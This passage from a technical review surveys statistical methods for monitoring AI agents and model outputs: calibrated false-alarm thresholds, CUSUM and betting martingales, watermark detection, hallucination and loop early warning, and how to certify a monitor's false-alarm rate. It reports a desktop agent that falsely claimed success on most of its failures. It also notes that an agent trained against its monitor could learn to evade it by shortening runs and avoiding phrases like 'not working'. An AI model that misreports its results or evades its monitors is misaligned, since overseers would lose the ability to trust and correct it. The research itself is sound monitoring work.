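| 300 | 15th | 9th | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 50th | 39th | 3.9% |

Conformal risk control has an average false-alarm rate just under 5% at every calibration-set size in the table. But a developer has only one calibration set, and with 100 successful runs there is a 44% chance that the resulting threshold has a true false-alarm rate above 5%. The binomial rule reduces that chance to below 5% but has less power, especially when there are few successful runs.

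Schirmer and colleagues compared both rules with two versions of E-valuator, one with a calibrated threshold and one with the threshold $1/a$. All the monitors received the same scores.

- On MATH, they monitored solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solves 90% of the problems, and by Mistral-7B, which solves 26%. The scores came from a model trained to judge individual reasoning steps.
- Anthropic's red-teaming data contain conversations in which people tried to get harmful replies from a language model. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, scored each turn.
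- FineHarm contains single replies with harmful passages, and a small classifier trained on this dataset scored every token.

Every monitor stayed within its budget except the $1/a$ version of E-valuator, which exceeded budgets of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. This may be because Mistral gets few problems right, which leaves the developer few successful runs to learn the null distribution from.

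The confidence-bound monitor and the calibrated E-valuator had about equal power on MATH. E-valuator had more power on the red-teaming conversations, and the single thresholds had more on FineHarm. The single thresholds also raised alarms earlier on all three datasets. On MATH, they flagged wrong solutions about halfway through.

This conflicts with Sadhuka and colleagues' results, because the confidence-bound monitor is nearly the same method as the calibrated score that performed poorly on HotpotQA. Better verifiers probably account for much of the difference. If each score already reflects the whole run so far and has a fine enough scale, a learned combination of scores adds little. The delay figures cover only the unsafe runs that a monitor detects, so a monitor that catches additional difficult cases late in the run appears slower than one that misses them.

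The choice of verifier mattered more than the choice of rule. Schirmer and colleagues replaced the model that judged each step with a signal that required no extra compute, the lowest probability Mistral had given to any token in the step. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, power fell from over 90% to about 50%.

The same calibration can limit missed detections instead. The developer calibrates on unsafe runs and picks the lowest threshold that still catches enough of them. The false-alarm rate then depends on the verifier's quality. Schirmer and colleagues present this as something E-valuator cannot do, but Sadhuka and colleagues note that their method can do it if the two hypotheses are swapped.

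### CURA and Learn-then-Test

In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) monitored an agent that operates a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The agent fully solved 290 of 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. It claimed success in 64 of its 71 failures, and in about 9,100 calls it never used the action for reporting failure.

CURA's score at each step combines six signals, including how many tokens the agent produces, how often its recent reasoning contains phrases such as "not working", and whether it keeps returning to the same screens. A CUSUM subtracts 0.5 from each score and accumulates the results. Unlike an endless deployment, the agent's run stops after at most 100 steps, so the developer can find a fixed threshold that few successful runs ever reach.

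They choose the threshold with Learn-then-Test, a general method that tests each candidate threshold against the null hypothesis that its false-alarm rate is above the budget. A binomial test on held-out successful runs checks the candidates in order from strictest to most lenient, $\theta_1>\theta_2>\dots$. For example, with 100 such runs and a 10% budget, a threshold passes at 95% confidence if it flags at most four runs. Testing stops at the first threshold that fails, and the monitor uses the last one that passed.

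Testing the thresholds in a fixed order keeps the problem of repeated looks from returning. The procedure can end with a threshold whose true rate is above the budget only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes, and the probability of that is at most 5%. When false alarms are the only concern, the result is the same as with E-valuator's binomial rule, apart from the spacing between candidate thresholds.

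Learn-then-Test can also handle several requirements at once. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) requires a robot monitor to rarely flag successful runs and to catch a minimum share of failures before they happen. If the scores are not good enough to meet both requirements, no threshold passes.

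Kumar and colleagues report that CURA detected 42.3% of failures with a false-alarm budget of 10%, and that half of these alarms came at least 31 steps before the run ended. The false-alarm rate was 6.6%, but it was measured on the same successful runs used to set the threshold, so it cannot confirm the guarantee. To check the guarantee independently, they randomly split the successful runs into three parts, for fitting the signals, setting the threshold and testing, and repeated this 200 times.

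| Budget | False alarms, same runs | Failures detected, same runs | False alarms, held-out runs | Failures detected, held-out splits | Splits over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 1.9% | 24% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 5.6% | 41% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 14.0% | 56% | 6.5% |

The method allows 5% of thresholds to exceed the budget. The 6.5% in the last row is consistent with this, because the rate measured on a small test set can be above 20% even when the true rate is lower.

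Two much simpler monitors also did fairly well. At a 10% budget, an alarm after 40 steps caught 34% of failures, and so did a CUSUM of token counts alone. CURA's advantage was larger at a 20% budget, where those two caught 47% and 38%. CURA detected 61% of failures on tasks that involve several applications, but only 22% on browser tasks and none of the five on documents and media players. The failures it missed were typically quick, with no repetition or other sign of trouble before the agent falsely claimed success.

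The harm from a false alarm depends on what the software does next. Kumar and colleagues calculated that stopping every run at the alarm, with a threshold that flags 10% of successes, would save 28% of the output tokens but lower the share of solved tasks from 80.3% to 72.3%. That drop is expected, since a tenth of the 290 successes is 29 tasks, or 8% of the total. When they instead had a stronger model advise the agent after an alarm, 38 of 46 wrongly flagged tasks still succeeded.

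A betting version of CURA converts each step into a conformal p-value, bets against the p-values being uniform, and for a 10% budget raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 10. It flagged 9.7% of successful runs, and its alarms came earlier but caught fewer failures. The measured rate is within the budget but does little to confirm the guarantee, because its margin of error is more than three percentage points even if it comes from all 290 successes. Ville's inequality also requires each p-value to be uniform given everything earlier in the run. An agent that has had one slow, repetitive step is likely to have another, so p-values that are uniform across all steps of successful runs may not meet that condition.

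### Calibrated thresholds and exact martingales

A threshold calibrated on each run's maximum score is valid only if future successful runs come from the same source as the calibration runs and have similar lengths, though it requires no assumption about what happens inside a run. Suppose the looks are independent and a developer calibrates the threshold to flag 5% of successful 20-step runs. If users then bring harder tasks that take more steps, the same threshold flags 14% of successful 60-step runs and 40% of successful 200-step runs. A test martingale with exact densities would keep the false alarm rate within 5% at any length.

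Even when the calibration runs have the right mix of lengths, the 5% false-alarm rate is an average over that mix. If half of the successful runs have 20 steps and half have 200, a threshold that flags 5% overall flags about 1% of the short ones and 9% of the long ones. Users with long tasks would see about 90% of the false alarms. A developer who wants the limit to hold for each group has to calibrate on each group separately, with at least 59 successful runs in each for a 5% limit at 95% confidence.

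A change of model or task can also break the guarantee. When Kumar and colleagues gave the agent a stronger planning model and kept CURA's old threshold, the false-alarm rate tripled. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which calibrates a robot monitor on familiar tasks, acknowledges that the assumption holds only approximately on new ones. Podolinsky and colleagues found that, on tasks outside the calibration data, their monitor still met its false-alarm target in 40% to 86% of the repetitions in which a threshold had passed, depending on the setting. Competing monitors did so in at most 21%.

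An exact martingale avoids these problems, but only if the developer knows how the next score behaves in a successful run, given the whole run so far. This is very hard to know for a learned verifier. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an agent's earlier decisions change the distribution of its later states, and that whether a step was right may depend on how the task ends. Sadhuka and colleagues suggest assuming that scores are independent across steps, which would allow an exact e-process, but a verifier's scores generally aren't independent.

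| | Threshold calibrated on maxima | Exact martingale, alarm at $1/a$ |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer needs | Labelled successful runs from the same source as future ones | The distribution of the next score given the past, in successful runs |
| Suitable statistics | Any score | Only fair or worse-than-fair bets |
| Run length | As in the calibration runs | Any |
| Who bears the false alarms | The average is within budget, but some groups may exceed it | Every group is within budget if the bets are fair for it |
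| Risk from calibration | The threshold may be too low by chance | None |

A developer can avoid specifying a full distribution by betting against a limit on expected risk. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) does this for agents that search documents and call tools. Its statistic grows when the risk at a step exceeds a permitted level, and the false-alarm guarantee at a threshold of $1/a$ holds as long as the expected risk, given the past, never exceeds that level. But the method needs a measure of risk at every step, and the guarantee does not cover a successful run with one very risky stretch, because such a run violates the null hypothesis.

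Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, keep the threshold $1/a$ but get their guarantee from calibration. Their monitor applies simple learned rules, such as "the agent repeats an earlier action and the tool call fails". Write $X_s=1$ if a rule fires at step $s$ and $X_s=0$ otherwise. The wealth is

$$E_t=\prod_{s=1}^{t}\frac{e^{\lambda X_s}}{1-p_0+p_0e^{\lambda}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet and $p_0$ is a reference rate that the developer learns from labelled runs. As long as the share of steps on which a rule has fired is at most $p_0$, the wealth cannot rise above 1. The monitor therefore rarely raises a false alarm if $p_0$ is above the highest such share in most successful runs, which is again a condition on a run's maximum. Chen and colleagues use the same runs to learn the rules and to calibrate them, and their proof requires that replacing a single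 run hardly changes the result. On coding tasks from SWE-bench Lite, the monitor flagged 13.6% of the runs that needed no intervention and saved 34% of the tokens.

CURA's threshold comes only from successful runs, so new kinds of failure don't affect its false-alarm guarantee, but they can reduce its power to detect failures without any warning. Kumar and colleagues advise developers never to train an agent against its own monitor, because the agent could learn to keep its runs short and avoid phrases such as "not working" while failing just as often.

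## June–November 2026: alarms while a response is being written

An agent's run rarely lasts more than a hundred steps, but a monitor that scores every token may check its threshold thousands of times during a single response. If a response can have 4,096 tokens and the false-alarm rate can be at most 5% per response, the union bound limits the false-positive rate of each check to about one in 82,000. To justify a less strict threshold, a developer needs either a known null distribution or labelled responses.

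### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets anyone with a secret key recognise a model's text. Here, an alarm means "this text carries the watermark", and the null hypothesis is that it does not. The watermark's design determines the null distribution, so the detector needs no labelled text.

In a Gumbel-max watermark, the key and the preceding words determine a random-looking number $U_w$ between 0 and 1 for every word $w$ in the vocabulary. If the model gives word $w$ probability $p_w$, the software writes the word with the highest value of $U_w^{1/p_w}$. Each word still appears with probability $p_w$, so a reader without the key notices nothing. The detector recomputes the numbers and records $R_t$, the one that belongs to the word at position $t$. In text written without the key, $R_t$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In watermarked text it tends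 to be high, with density

$$f(r)=\sum_w r^{1/p_w-1}.$$

If the model is choosing between two equally likely words, this density is $2r$. A gambler can then multiply the wealth by $2R_t$, which averages 1 without the watermark. If the model always had such a choice, the wealth in watermarked text would typically reach 20 after about 16 words. If it always gave one word a 90% probability and another 10%, this would take about 100 words. If the model is certain of the next word, the density is 1 and the word provides no evidence.

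The detector does not know the model's probabilities. Ma (2026), in *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection*, therefore averages the density over many possibilities. Let $\Delta$ be the probability that the model gives to all words other than its favourite. Ma lets $\Delta$ range from 0.1% to 50% and considers several ways of dividing it among the other words. The averaged density, fixed before the next word is seen, is the predictive likelihood ratio $E_t$ (the null density is 1, so there is nothing to divide by). The wealth is the product

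$$B_t=E_1E_2\cdots E_t .$$

$B_t$ is a test martingale, so an alarm set to go off when $B_t$ reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever doing so on unmarked text, even if the assumed probabilities are wrong.

Ma compares two versions. In the shared version, $\Delta$ is the same throughout a text, so the detector can use earlier words to estimate it. In the tokenwise version, every word has a new $\Delta$, so earlier words provide no information about it. The main test used 5,000 simulated watermarked texts with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and one $\Delta$ per text. When the detector checked each text once, after 700 words, with a threshold calibrated to 5% false alarms, the shared version missed 7 texts and the tokenwise version missed 21. About 7 of 5,000 such texts can be expected to contain only the model's most probable words, which probably explains why the shared version could hardly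 do better. When the detector checked after every word, with an alarm threshold of 20, the shared version again missed fewer texts.

Power depends on how $\Delta$ is assumed to be divided among the other words. The simplest version assumes an equal division among all of them. When one other word had all of $\Delta$, this version missed 7.3% of texts in a single look at 700 words, while a version that also allows for narrow divisions missed 2.7%.

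Not every implementation has the exact guarantee. The shared version with an equal division has it, apart from computer rounding, because it evaluates its density directly. The tokenwise version and all versions with more flexible divisions use interpolated tables. If a tabulated density adds up to slightly more than 1, every bet slightly favours the gambler. For the tokenwise version with an equal division, Ma estimates the total at about one hundred-millionth below 1, but has no proof that it cannot exceed 1. Even a total that far above 1 would raise the 5% bound by less than 0.0001 percentage points over 700 words, so the missing proof matters little in practice.

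Repeated phrases are a more serious problem. If the key produces the same numbers whenever the preceding words are the same, a repeated phrase repeats its values of $R_t$, and a gambler who has already seen them is no longer making a fair bet. Suppose a human author uses a phrase five times, and one word in it has $R_t=0.95$ each time. With the bet $2R_t$, that word's five occurrences multiply the wealth by about 25, enough for a false alarm. Ma therefore claims no time-uniform guarantee for the real text in the study, which came from two small language models.

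Ma tested only single looks on that text. Every method found fewer than 20% of watermarked texts within 100 tokens when the models chose their words almost deterministically, and nearly all of them when the choice was much more random. At intermediate levels of randomness, an older and simpler score, the sum of $Z_t=-\ln(1-R_t)$, generally separated watermarked from unmarked texts slightly better than the likelihood ratios did. This score can also be turned into a bet, since $(1-\lambda)e^{\lambda Z_t}$ averages 1 on unmarked text for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

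### The first token of a hallucination

No key fixes the null distribution for harmful or false text, so a developer has to learn from examples how scores behave before and after a failure begins. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) treats the first token of a hallucination as a changepoint. The data come from RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which people marked every passage that the source material did not support. Of the 2,700 test responses, 943 contained at least one such passage.

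Itkin models each token in a response as having a hidden state, faithful or hallucinated, that depends only on the previous token's state. The probability that the next token is hallucinated is about 0.44% after a faithful token and 90.7% after a hallucinated one, so a hallucination lasts 11 tokens on average. Letting the state depend on two, three or four earlier tokens improved the fit by less than 0.35% per added token.

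The detector sees 33 measurements for each token, including the probability the model gave it and a score for whether the source supports the text. Itkin estimates that each hallucinated token supplies about $D=3.5$ units of evidence, on the logarithmic scale used for the gambler's wealth. Lorden's limit on the delay is then

$$\frac{\ln 100}{3.5}\approx1.3\text{ tokens}$$

for an average run length of 100 tokens. A different estimate of $D$ gives 1.6 tokens. Both are rough guides, because 100 tokens is a short average run length and successive measurements are correlated.

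Itkin's 1% false-alarm rate is per token. A response has about 120 tokens, so 70% of clean responses would have at least one false alarm if the alarms were independent. The actual share is probably lower because false alarms cluster. Itkin notes that a detector would need a rate of about one false alarm per 10,000 tokens to flag only 1% of clean responses. At that rate, the theoretical limit would rise only to about 2.6 tokens, but real detectors would catch fewer hallucinations.

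They already miss most of them at the looser one:

| Detector at one false alarm per 100 tokens | Average delay when it catches the onset | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score for each token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear score for each token | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network, threshold on its score | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network, score accumulated by CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

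A recurrent network carries information forward from token to token, so its score already draws on the whole response so far. The fastest detector in the table also catches the fewest onsets, so its average delay may be misleadingly short. If each miss counts as a delay until the end of the response, the average delay is 56 to 66 tokens. Even the 11.5-token delay is about as long as an average hallucination, so the alarm often sounds after the false passage has ended.

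Itkin splits the improvement from 30.8 to 11.5 tokens into three steps. Replacing the linear score with a nonlinear one saves 12.9 tokens, about two-thirds of the total. Accumulating the nonlinear score with a CUSUM saves another 4.5, a little under a quarter. Replacing the nonlinear score with the recurrent network saves the last 1.9, which is within the margin of error. When Itkin retrained the detectors five times, accumulation saved 3.4 tokens on average. Accumulation therefore helps, but a developer with limited time would gain more from improving the score.

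The learned score also explains much of the distance from the theoretical limit. Let $Y$ be the amount that a token adds to the CUSUM before the floor at zero. Choose $\omega$ so that $e^{\omega Y}$ averages 1 on faithful tokens, which turns the score into a fair bet if tokens are independent. The delay is then approximately

$$\frac{\ln(\text{average run length})}{\omega\,E[Y\mid\text{hallucinated}]} .$$

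The denominator is the rate at which the bet gains evidence, and it cannot exceed $D$. For the recurrent network this rate is 0.78, less than a quarter of 3.5, so the formula predicts a delay of 5.9 tokens. Neighbouring scores are strongly correlated, contrary to the formula's assumption, which explains at least part of the remaining factor of two.

Rescaling the score cannot help, because multiplying $Y$ by a constant divides $\omega$ by the same constant. Changing the shape of the score raised the rate by only 12%. Itkin also had a model answer each question five more times and measured how much the new answers contradicted each sentence, but this did not make the detector faster. Measurements from inside the model might help more, but a developer who can see only the model's output cannot get them.

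### Warning before a failure begins

Itkin counts an alarm before the onset as a miss. For a failure that builds up gradually, such an alarm could be the most useful kind, because software can stop or redirect the response before anything goes wrong. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) proposes an evaluation method called PREWARN, which classes an alarm before the onset as an early warning and an alarm after it as a detection.

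PREWARN first uses validation data to find the lowest threshold at which no more than, say, 5% of healthy responses raise an alarm at one or more tokens. As with agents, this threshold is based on the maximum score in each run, but it includes no margin for an unlucky calibration set. The monitor then runs on new responses with that threshold fixed, and the evaluator compares the first alarm in each failing response with the onset.

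They tested it on repetition loops, in which a model repeats the same text until it reaches its length limit. Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B each generated ten responses per prompt for 3,630 prompts, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. Another language model marked where each loop began, and people checked every response in the test data that had reached the limit. In the main test set, 3.2% of Apertus's responses, 7.8% of Llama's and 8.6% of Mistral's ended in a loop.

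The monitors are linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations at each token. De Negri and colleagues trained them to start firing 256 tokens before a loop begins and continue from there. A frozen probe reads the activations as they are, which takes almost no extra computation. An adapted probe first passes the text through a slightly retrained copy of the model's layers, which requires a second computation for every token.

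With a false-alarm budget of 5%, the probes flagged 4.5% to 5.6% of healthy test responses. A monitor that raised alarms at random could flag only about one token in 10,000 within this budget, a hundredth of the rate in Itkin's main comparison.

### Why AUROC hides the timing

Researchers usually evaluate such probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing response scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. A response's score is normally its highest token score, so AUROC does not measure when the alarm sounds.

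A trivial rule that raises an alarm only if the response reaches token 4,096 has an AUROC of about 0.999 on all three models, because every loop reaches that token and hardly any healthy response does. But in a typical loop, its alarm comes thousands of tokens too late.

De Negri and colleagues also altered the scores of three real probes on Apertus. In one version they kept only the highest score in each response, which usually lies deep inside the loop. In another they shuffled the token scores within each response. Neither change affects the highest score, so AUROC and the calibrated threshold stayed the same. But with a 1% budget, the first alarm preceded the loop in only 1% to 2% of detected loops in the first version, and in 95% to 96% in the second. With the original scores it did so in 24% to 43%. (The shuffled version could not work in deployment, because it moves scores from inside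 the loop to an earlier point.)

A developer who selects a probe by AUROC may choose the wrong one. Among 27 probes for Apertus, the ranking by AUROC on validation data agreed only weakly with the ranking by the share of the 256 tokens before a loop that each probe flagged on test data. Ranking the probes by that share on validation data predicted the test ranking much better.

### Early on two models, late on the third

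The table shows the median position of the first alarm relative to the start of the loop, among the loops that raised an alarm.

| Model and probe | 1% budget | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, frozen | 38 tokens after | 172 before | 253 before |
| Apertus, adapted | 44 after | 232 before | 369 before |
| Llama, frozen | 250 after | 137 before | 368 before |
| Llama, adapted | 414 after | 182 before | 411 before |
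| Mistral, frozen | 300 after | 108 after | 57 after |
| Mistral, adapted | 140 after | 44 after | 40 before |

At the 5% budget, the median alarm on Apertus and Llama comes 137 to 232 tokens before the loop. The first alarm comes before the loop in 58% to 72% of cases on these models, compared with 25% and 34% for random alarms. On Mistral, the first alarm comes before the loop in 26% of cases with the frozen probe and 39% with the adapted one, compared with 17% for random alarms. Simple formulas that measure repeated words or the model's confidence gave early warnings about as often as random alarms, or less often.

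How early the alarm comes depends heavily on the false-alarm budget. With a 1% budget, the median alarm comes after the loop has started on all three models. An operator who can tolerate very few interruptions can therefore use the monitor to detect loops, but not for early warning.

Even at a 5% false-alarm rate, a warning is often wrong because loops are rare. In 1,000 Apertus responses, the frozen probe would give about 21 early warnings of real loops and about 54 false alarms on healthy responses. Stopping a response at every alarm would be a poor policy at those rates. A milder reaction, such as a closer check by another model, would be easier to justify.

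De Negri and colleagues suggest that the alarms are late on Mistral because its activations may contain little or no sign of a loop until the loop begins. This is supported by the fact that the probes flag tokens just before the onset about as often as they flag much earlier tokens. Mistral's loops also start sooner, which leaves less text in which to give a warning. Judging by the delay of the rule that waits for token 4,096, the median loop starts at about token 410 on Mistral, compared with 820 on Apertus and 1,140 on Llama.

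On Apertus and Llama, the probes may partly measure response length. Loops in these models usually start after a typical healthy response has ended, so a response that is still running is more likely to be a looping one. The probes also flag more tokens in healthy responses as those responses get longer. De Negri and colleagues do not rule out that length explains some of the early warning. However, their definition of onset can understate how early the probes warn. They place onset at the first copy of the repeated text, before a reader could notice any repetition, so an alarm during that copy counts as late even though it precedes the visible failure.

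The warnings transferred less well than the false-alarm limit. On programming and medical questions that were absent from training and calibration, every probe flagged fewer than 1% of healthy responses, but the frozen probes' first alarm preceded the loop in only 20% of cases on Llama and 12% on Mistral. Because the false-alarm rate was so far below the 5% limit, the threshold was probably stricter than necessary for those questions, and calibrating on them might recover some of the early warnings. The adapted probe on Apertus warned before all 24 loops, but that is a small sample.

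### Requiring several flags in a row

A common way to reduce false alarms is to wait until several consecutive tokens are above the threshold. If the threshold stays the same, this also delays alarms on real failures, so a fair comparison keeps the allowed level of false alarms fixed and lowers the threshold as the required number of consecutive tokens rises.

De Negri and colleagues made this comparison with 1, 16 and 64 consecutive flags at a 5% budget. With the adapted probe that reads the same layer of Apertus as the frozen one, the results at the two extremes were as follows:

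| | 1 flag | 64 flags in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged share of the 256 tokens before a loop | 52% | 71% |
| Loops with the first alarm before the onset | 70% | 67% |
| Median first alarm | 214 tokens before | 177 before |

Warning coverage, in the first row, makes the stricter rule look better. Coverage rises because the lower threshold flags more tokens, but many of those flags are too isolated to trigger an alarm. The alarm itself comes 37 tokens later.

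The loss comes from waiting for 64 flags in a row. The alarm sounds 63 tokens after the first of them, so on Apertus the run that triggers it typically begins 240 tokens before the loop. The lower threshold makes the run start 26 tokens earlier, but the alarm then has to wait 63 tokens for the remaining flags. With Mistral's frozen probe, the earlier start and the wait almost cancel. The run begins about 51 tokens after the onset, compared with 108 for a single flag, but the alarm sounds at 114.

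Bax and colleagues require repeated crossings to recover power lost to the union bound. That reason does not apply to a threshold calibrated on complete responses. Requiring consecutive crossings could still help if isolated spikes in a monitor's scores force a very high threshold, because ignoring those spikes would allow a much lower one. A developer can test this by calibrating the single-crossing and consecutive-crossing rules to flag the same share of healthy responses, then comparing when their alarms sound.

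## 2026: measuring a monitoring policy's own false-alarm rate

A calibrated threshold should keep a monitor's false alarms within budget, but the calibration may have gone wrong, or the deployed software may differ from the version the developer calibrated. To check, an evaluator tests the finished monitor on new safe runs and counts its alarms. The evaluator also decides when to stop collecting runs, which can reintroduce the problem of repeated looks.

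### A procedure for a finished monitor

The evaluation has four steps:

1. Freeze the whole policy: the model that produces the scores and its prompt, the threshold, the timing of the looks, the number of crossings that an alarm requires, and the maximum length of a run. Fix the definition of a safe run as well.
2. Keep three separate sets of runs, one for fitting the score, one for choosing the threshold and one for the test.
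3. Let the monitor watch each safe test run to its end, and count the run once, as flagged or silent, however many looks crossed the threshold.
4. Report the number of safe runs, the number flagged, and an upper bound on the false-alarm rate as well as the observed rate.

Freezing matters because a test set becomes a calibration set as soon as its results influence the monitor. Suppose the true false-alarm rate is just above 5%, and the developer accepts the monitor if 59 new safe runs produce no alarm. The monitor passes by luck 4.8% of the time. If the developer rewords the prompt after each failure without changing the false-alarm rate, and retests on 59 new safe runs each time, the chance of passing at least once reaches 50% by the 14th attempt.

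Testing a monitor on the same runs used to build its baseline also makes its false-alarm rate look lower than it is. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, score an agent's run by how far the model's internal activations are from their average in trusted successful runs. When they score a trusted run, they leave it out of the average to avoid this bias.

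Whether to count false alarms per call or per episode should depend on what an alarm does. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a probe that checks an agent's calls for signs that it is about to leak information. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5% per call, the probe flags at least one call in 59% of episodes. If flags were independent, the figure would be about 69%, but it is lower because they cluster in the same episodes. The 5% rate describes a reviewer's workload if each flag sends one call for review, but the 59% rate is the relevant one if a flag stops the agent.

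For $k$ alarms in $n$ independent safe runs, the 95% upper bound is the rate at which $k$ or fewer alarms would have a probability of exactly 5%. With no alarms it is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n .$$

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same formula to safety tests. If a model produces no harmful output in 520 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful output is 0.57%. The paper also calculates that a model that produces harmful output for 0.1% of prompts will produce none in a set of 313 prompts 73.1% of the time.

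Published false-alarm rates are often estimated from few safe runs. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether monitors can recognise decisions that an agent should disclose to its user, and measures false alarms on 50 samples per benchmark. Even a monitor that flagged none of the 50 would have an upper confidence bound of 5.8% on its false-alarm rate. On one benchmark, GLM-5.3 in its better configuration flagged six of the 50 (12%), which gives an upper bound of 22%.

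### Why a fixed test needs 59 runs, or 93 with one alarm

To claim with 95% confidence that a monitor's false-alarm rate is at most 5%, the evaluator tests the null hypothesis that the rate is above 5%. Rejecting this hypothesis by mistake means certifying a monitor that raises too many false alarms.

A bad monitor is hardest to recognise when its false-alarm rate is barely above 5%. Such a monitor raises no alarm on $n$ independent safe runs with probability $0.95^n$, which first falls below 5% at $n=59$. The same calculation gives the size of the smallest usable calibration set, but the test needs 59 runs in addition to the calibration runs.

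An evaluator who wants to allow for one alarm adds the probability of exactly one, which can occur at any of the $n$ runs:

$$0.95^{n}+n\times0.05\times0.95^{\,n-1}\le 0.05 .$$

At $n=92$ the left side is 0.0521, and at $n=93$ it is 0.04998, so the test needs 93 runs.

The evaluator has to choose between these plans beforehand. The shorter plan often fails a good monitor. If the true rate is 1%, 59 runs produce no alarms only 55% of the time, while 93 runs produce at most one alarm 76% of the time.

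### Stopping when the target is met

An evaluator might start with the shorter plan and extend it if necessary, recomputing the upper bound after every run and stopping once it is at most 5%. That happens at run 59 if there have been no alarms, at run 93 if there has been one, at run 124 if there have been two, and so on. Asiaee notes that researchers who evaluate explanations of neural networks often check their results this way, after 100, 500 or 1,000 trials.

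A monitor with a rate just above 5% now has many chances to pass. It passes at run 59 with probability 4.8%. To pass at run 93 instead, it must raise its one alarm during the first 59 runs and stay silent in the other 92, which has a probability of

$$59\times0.05\times0.95^{92}=2.6\% .$$

That already brings the total to 7.5%, and it rises to 9.3% by run 124 and 10.6% by run 153. If the evaluator could keep adding runs indefinitely, they would almost certainly certify the monitor eventually, for the reason Robbins gave in 1952. Each upper bound is correct for a fixed number of runs, and the error comes entirely from choosing when to stop.

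### A test martingale: 73 runs, or 113 with one alarm

An evaluator who wants to read the result after every run can bet instead. The gambler bets that the false-alarm rate is 1%, against the null hypothesis that it is 5% or more:

- a silent run multiplies the wealth by $0.99/0.95\approx1.042$;
- an alarm multiplies it by $0.01/0.05=0.2$.

At a rate of exactly 5% these odds are fair, and at any higher rate the gambler loses on average. By Ville's inequality, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if the monitor is bad. With no alarms, the evaluator needs

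$$n\ge\frac{\ln 20}{\ln(0.99/0.95)}=\frac{2.996}{0.04124}=72.6,$$

or 73 runs. One alarm costs the gambler four-fifths of the wealth, so the silent runs have to multiply it by 100 instead of 20:

$$n-1\ge\frac{\ln 100}{0.04124}=111.7 .$$

That makes 112 silent runs and one alarm, or 113 in total. Each further alarm adds another 40 runs.

| Alarms so far | Fixed test, number of runs chosen beforehand | Test martingale, read after every run |
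|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 |
| 1 | 93 | 113 |
| 2 | 124 | 153 |
| 3 | 153 | 193 |

If there are no false alarms, being free to check the results at any point adds 14 runs. If the monitor's true rate is 1%, an evaluator using the 1% bet can certify it by run 73 in 48% of evaluations, by run 113 in 72% and by run 153 in 84%. Certification takes about 122 runs on average, and the evaluator doesn't have to guess in advance how many false alarms to allow for.

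This test also uses nearly all of its allowed error probability. A silent run raises the wealth by only 4%, so the wealth barely overshoots 20, and a monitor with a false-alarm rate of exactly 5% passes in about 4.9% of evaluations that continue indefinitely.

The 1% bet works poorly for a monitor whose false-alarm rate is only moderately below the 5% target. The wealth tends to grow only if fewer than about 2.5% of safe runs raise an alarm. A monitor with a true rate of 3% meets the target but would pass only about half the time, even with no limit on the number of runs. An evaluator who expects such a rate would do better to bet on 3%, or to split the dollar among several rates, as the betting-based confidence sequences do. The choice of method affects the number of runs needed far more than repeated checking does. Asiaee's simplest confidence sequence, which allows for the largest possible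 variance, would need about 4,200 runs without an alarm to bring its upper bound down to 5%.

### Reading many rates at once

Evaluators usually break the false-alarm rate down by topic, language or type of task. Each rate adds another chance of an error, and checking the rates repeatedly multiplies those chances. *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction* (Foo and Chang, 2026) measures the combined effect in a medical setting. A statistical model predicts each patient's risk of a rare outcome, and doctors refer patients whose risk is above a boundary. Analysts update the model at planned looks as new patients arrive.

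Foo and Chang constructed 40 patient profiles whose true risk was exactly on the boundary. Any interval that excluded the boundary was therefore wrong and would have certified a decision the data did not support. The table gives the share of 1,000 simulations in which at least one interval, across all profiles and looks, excluded the boundary.

| Looks | Ordinary 95% intervals | Simultaneous band |
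|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.9% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 53.9% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 65.1% | 0.5% |
| 12 | 70.6% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 76.2% | 0.4% |

The 18.9% in the first row comes from the 40 profiles alone, since there was only one look. With 40 independent intervals the rate would have been 87%, but all the intervals come from the same fitted model, so their errors tend to occur together. Repeated looks raise the rate from 18.9% to 76.2%.

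The simultaneous band uses the union bound to divide the permitted 5% error rate among all combinations of look and profile. With 20 looks there are 800 combinations, and each interval extends 4.00 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96. Matching the width of an ordinary interval takes about four times as much data. The band's actual error rate is less than a tenth of the permitted 5%, because the union bound ignores the overlap between looks and between profiles. The band also relies on a normal approximation and a schedule fixed in advance. For dense or unlimited looks, Foo and Chang recommend a confidence sequence instead.

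They also found that an estimate can be precise for the whole population but still uncertain for the people the decision affects. In records of births and infant deaths, a stopping rule based on the whole population was met after about 141,000 births, when the decision was still unresolved for 57% of the babies who might have needed a referral. An evaluator of monitors would make the same mistake by stopping once the estimate of the overall false-alarm rate is precise, if the rare tasks that cause most of the false alarms have hardly come up.

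### Choosing what to label and comparing policies

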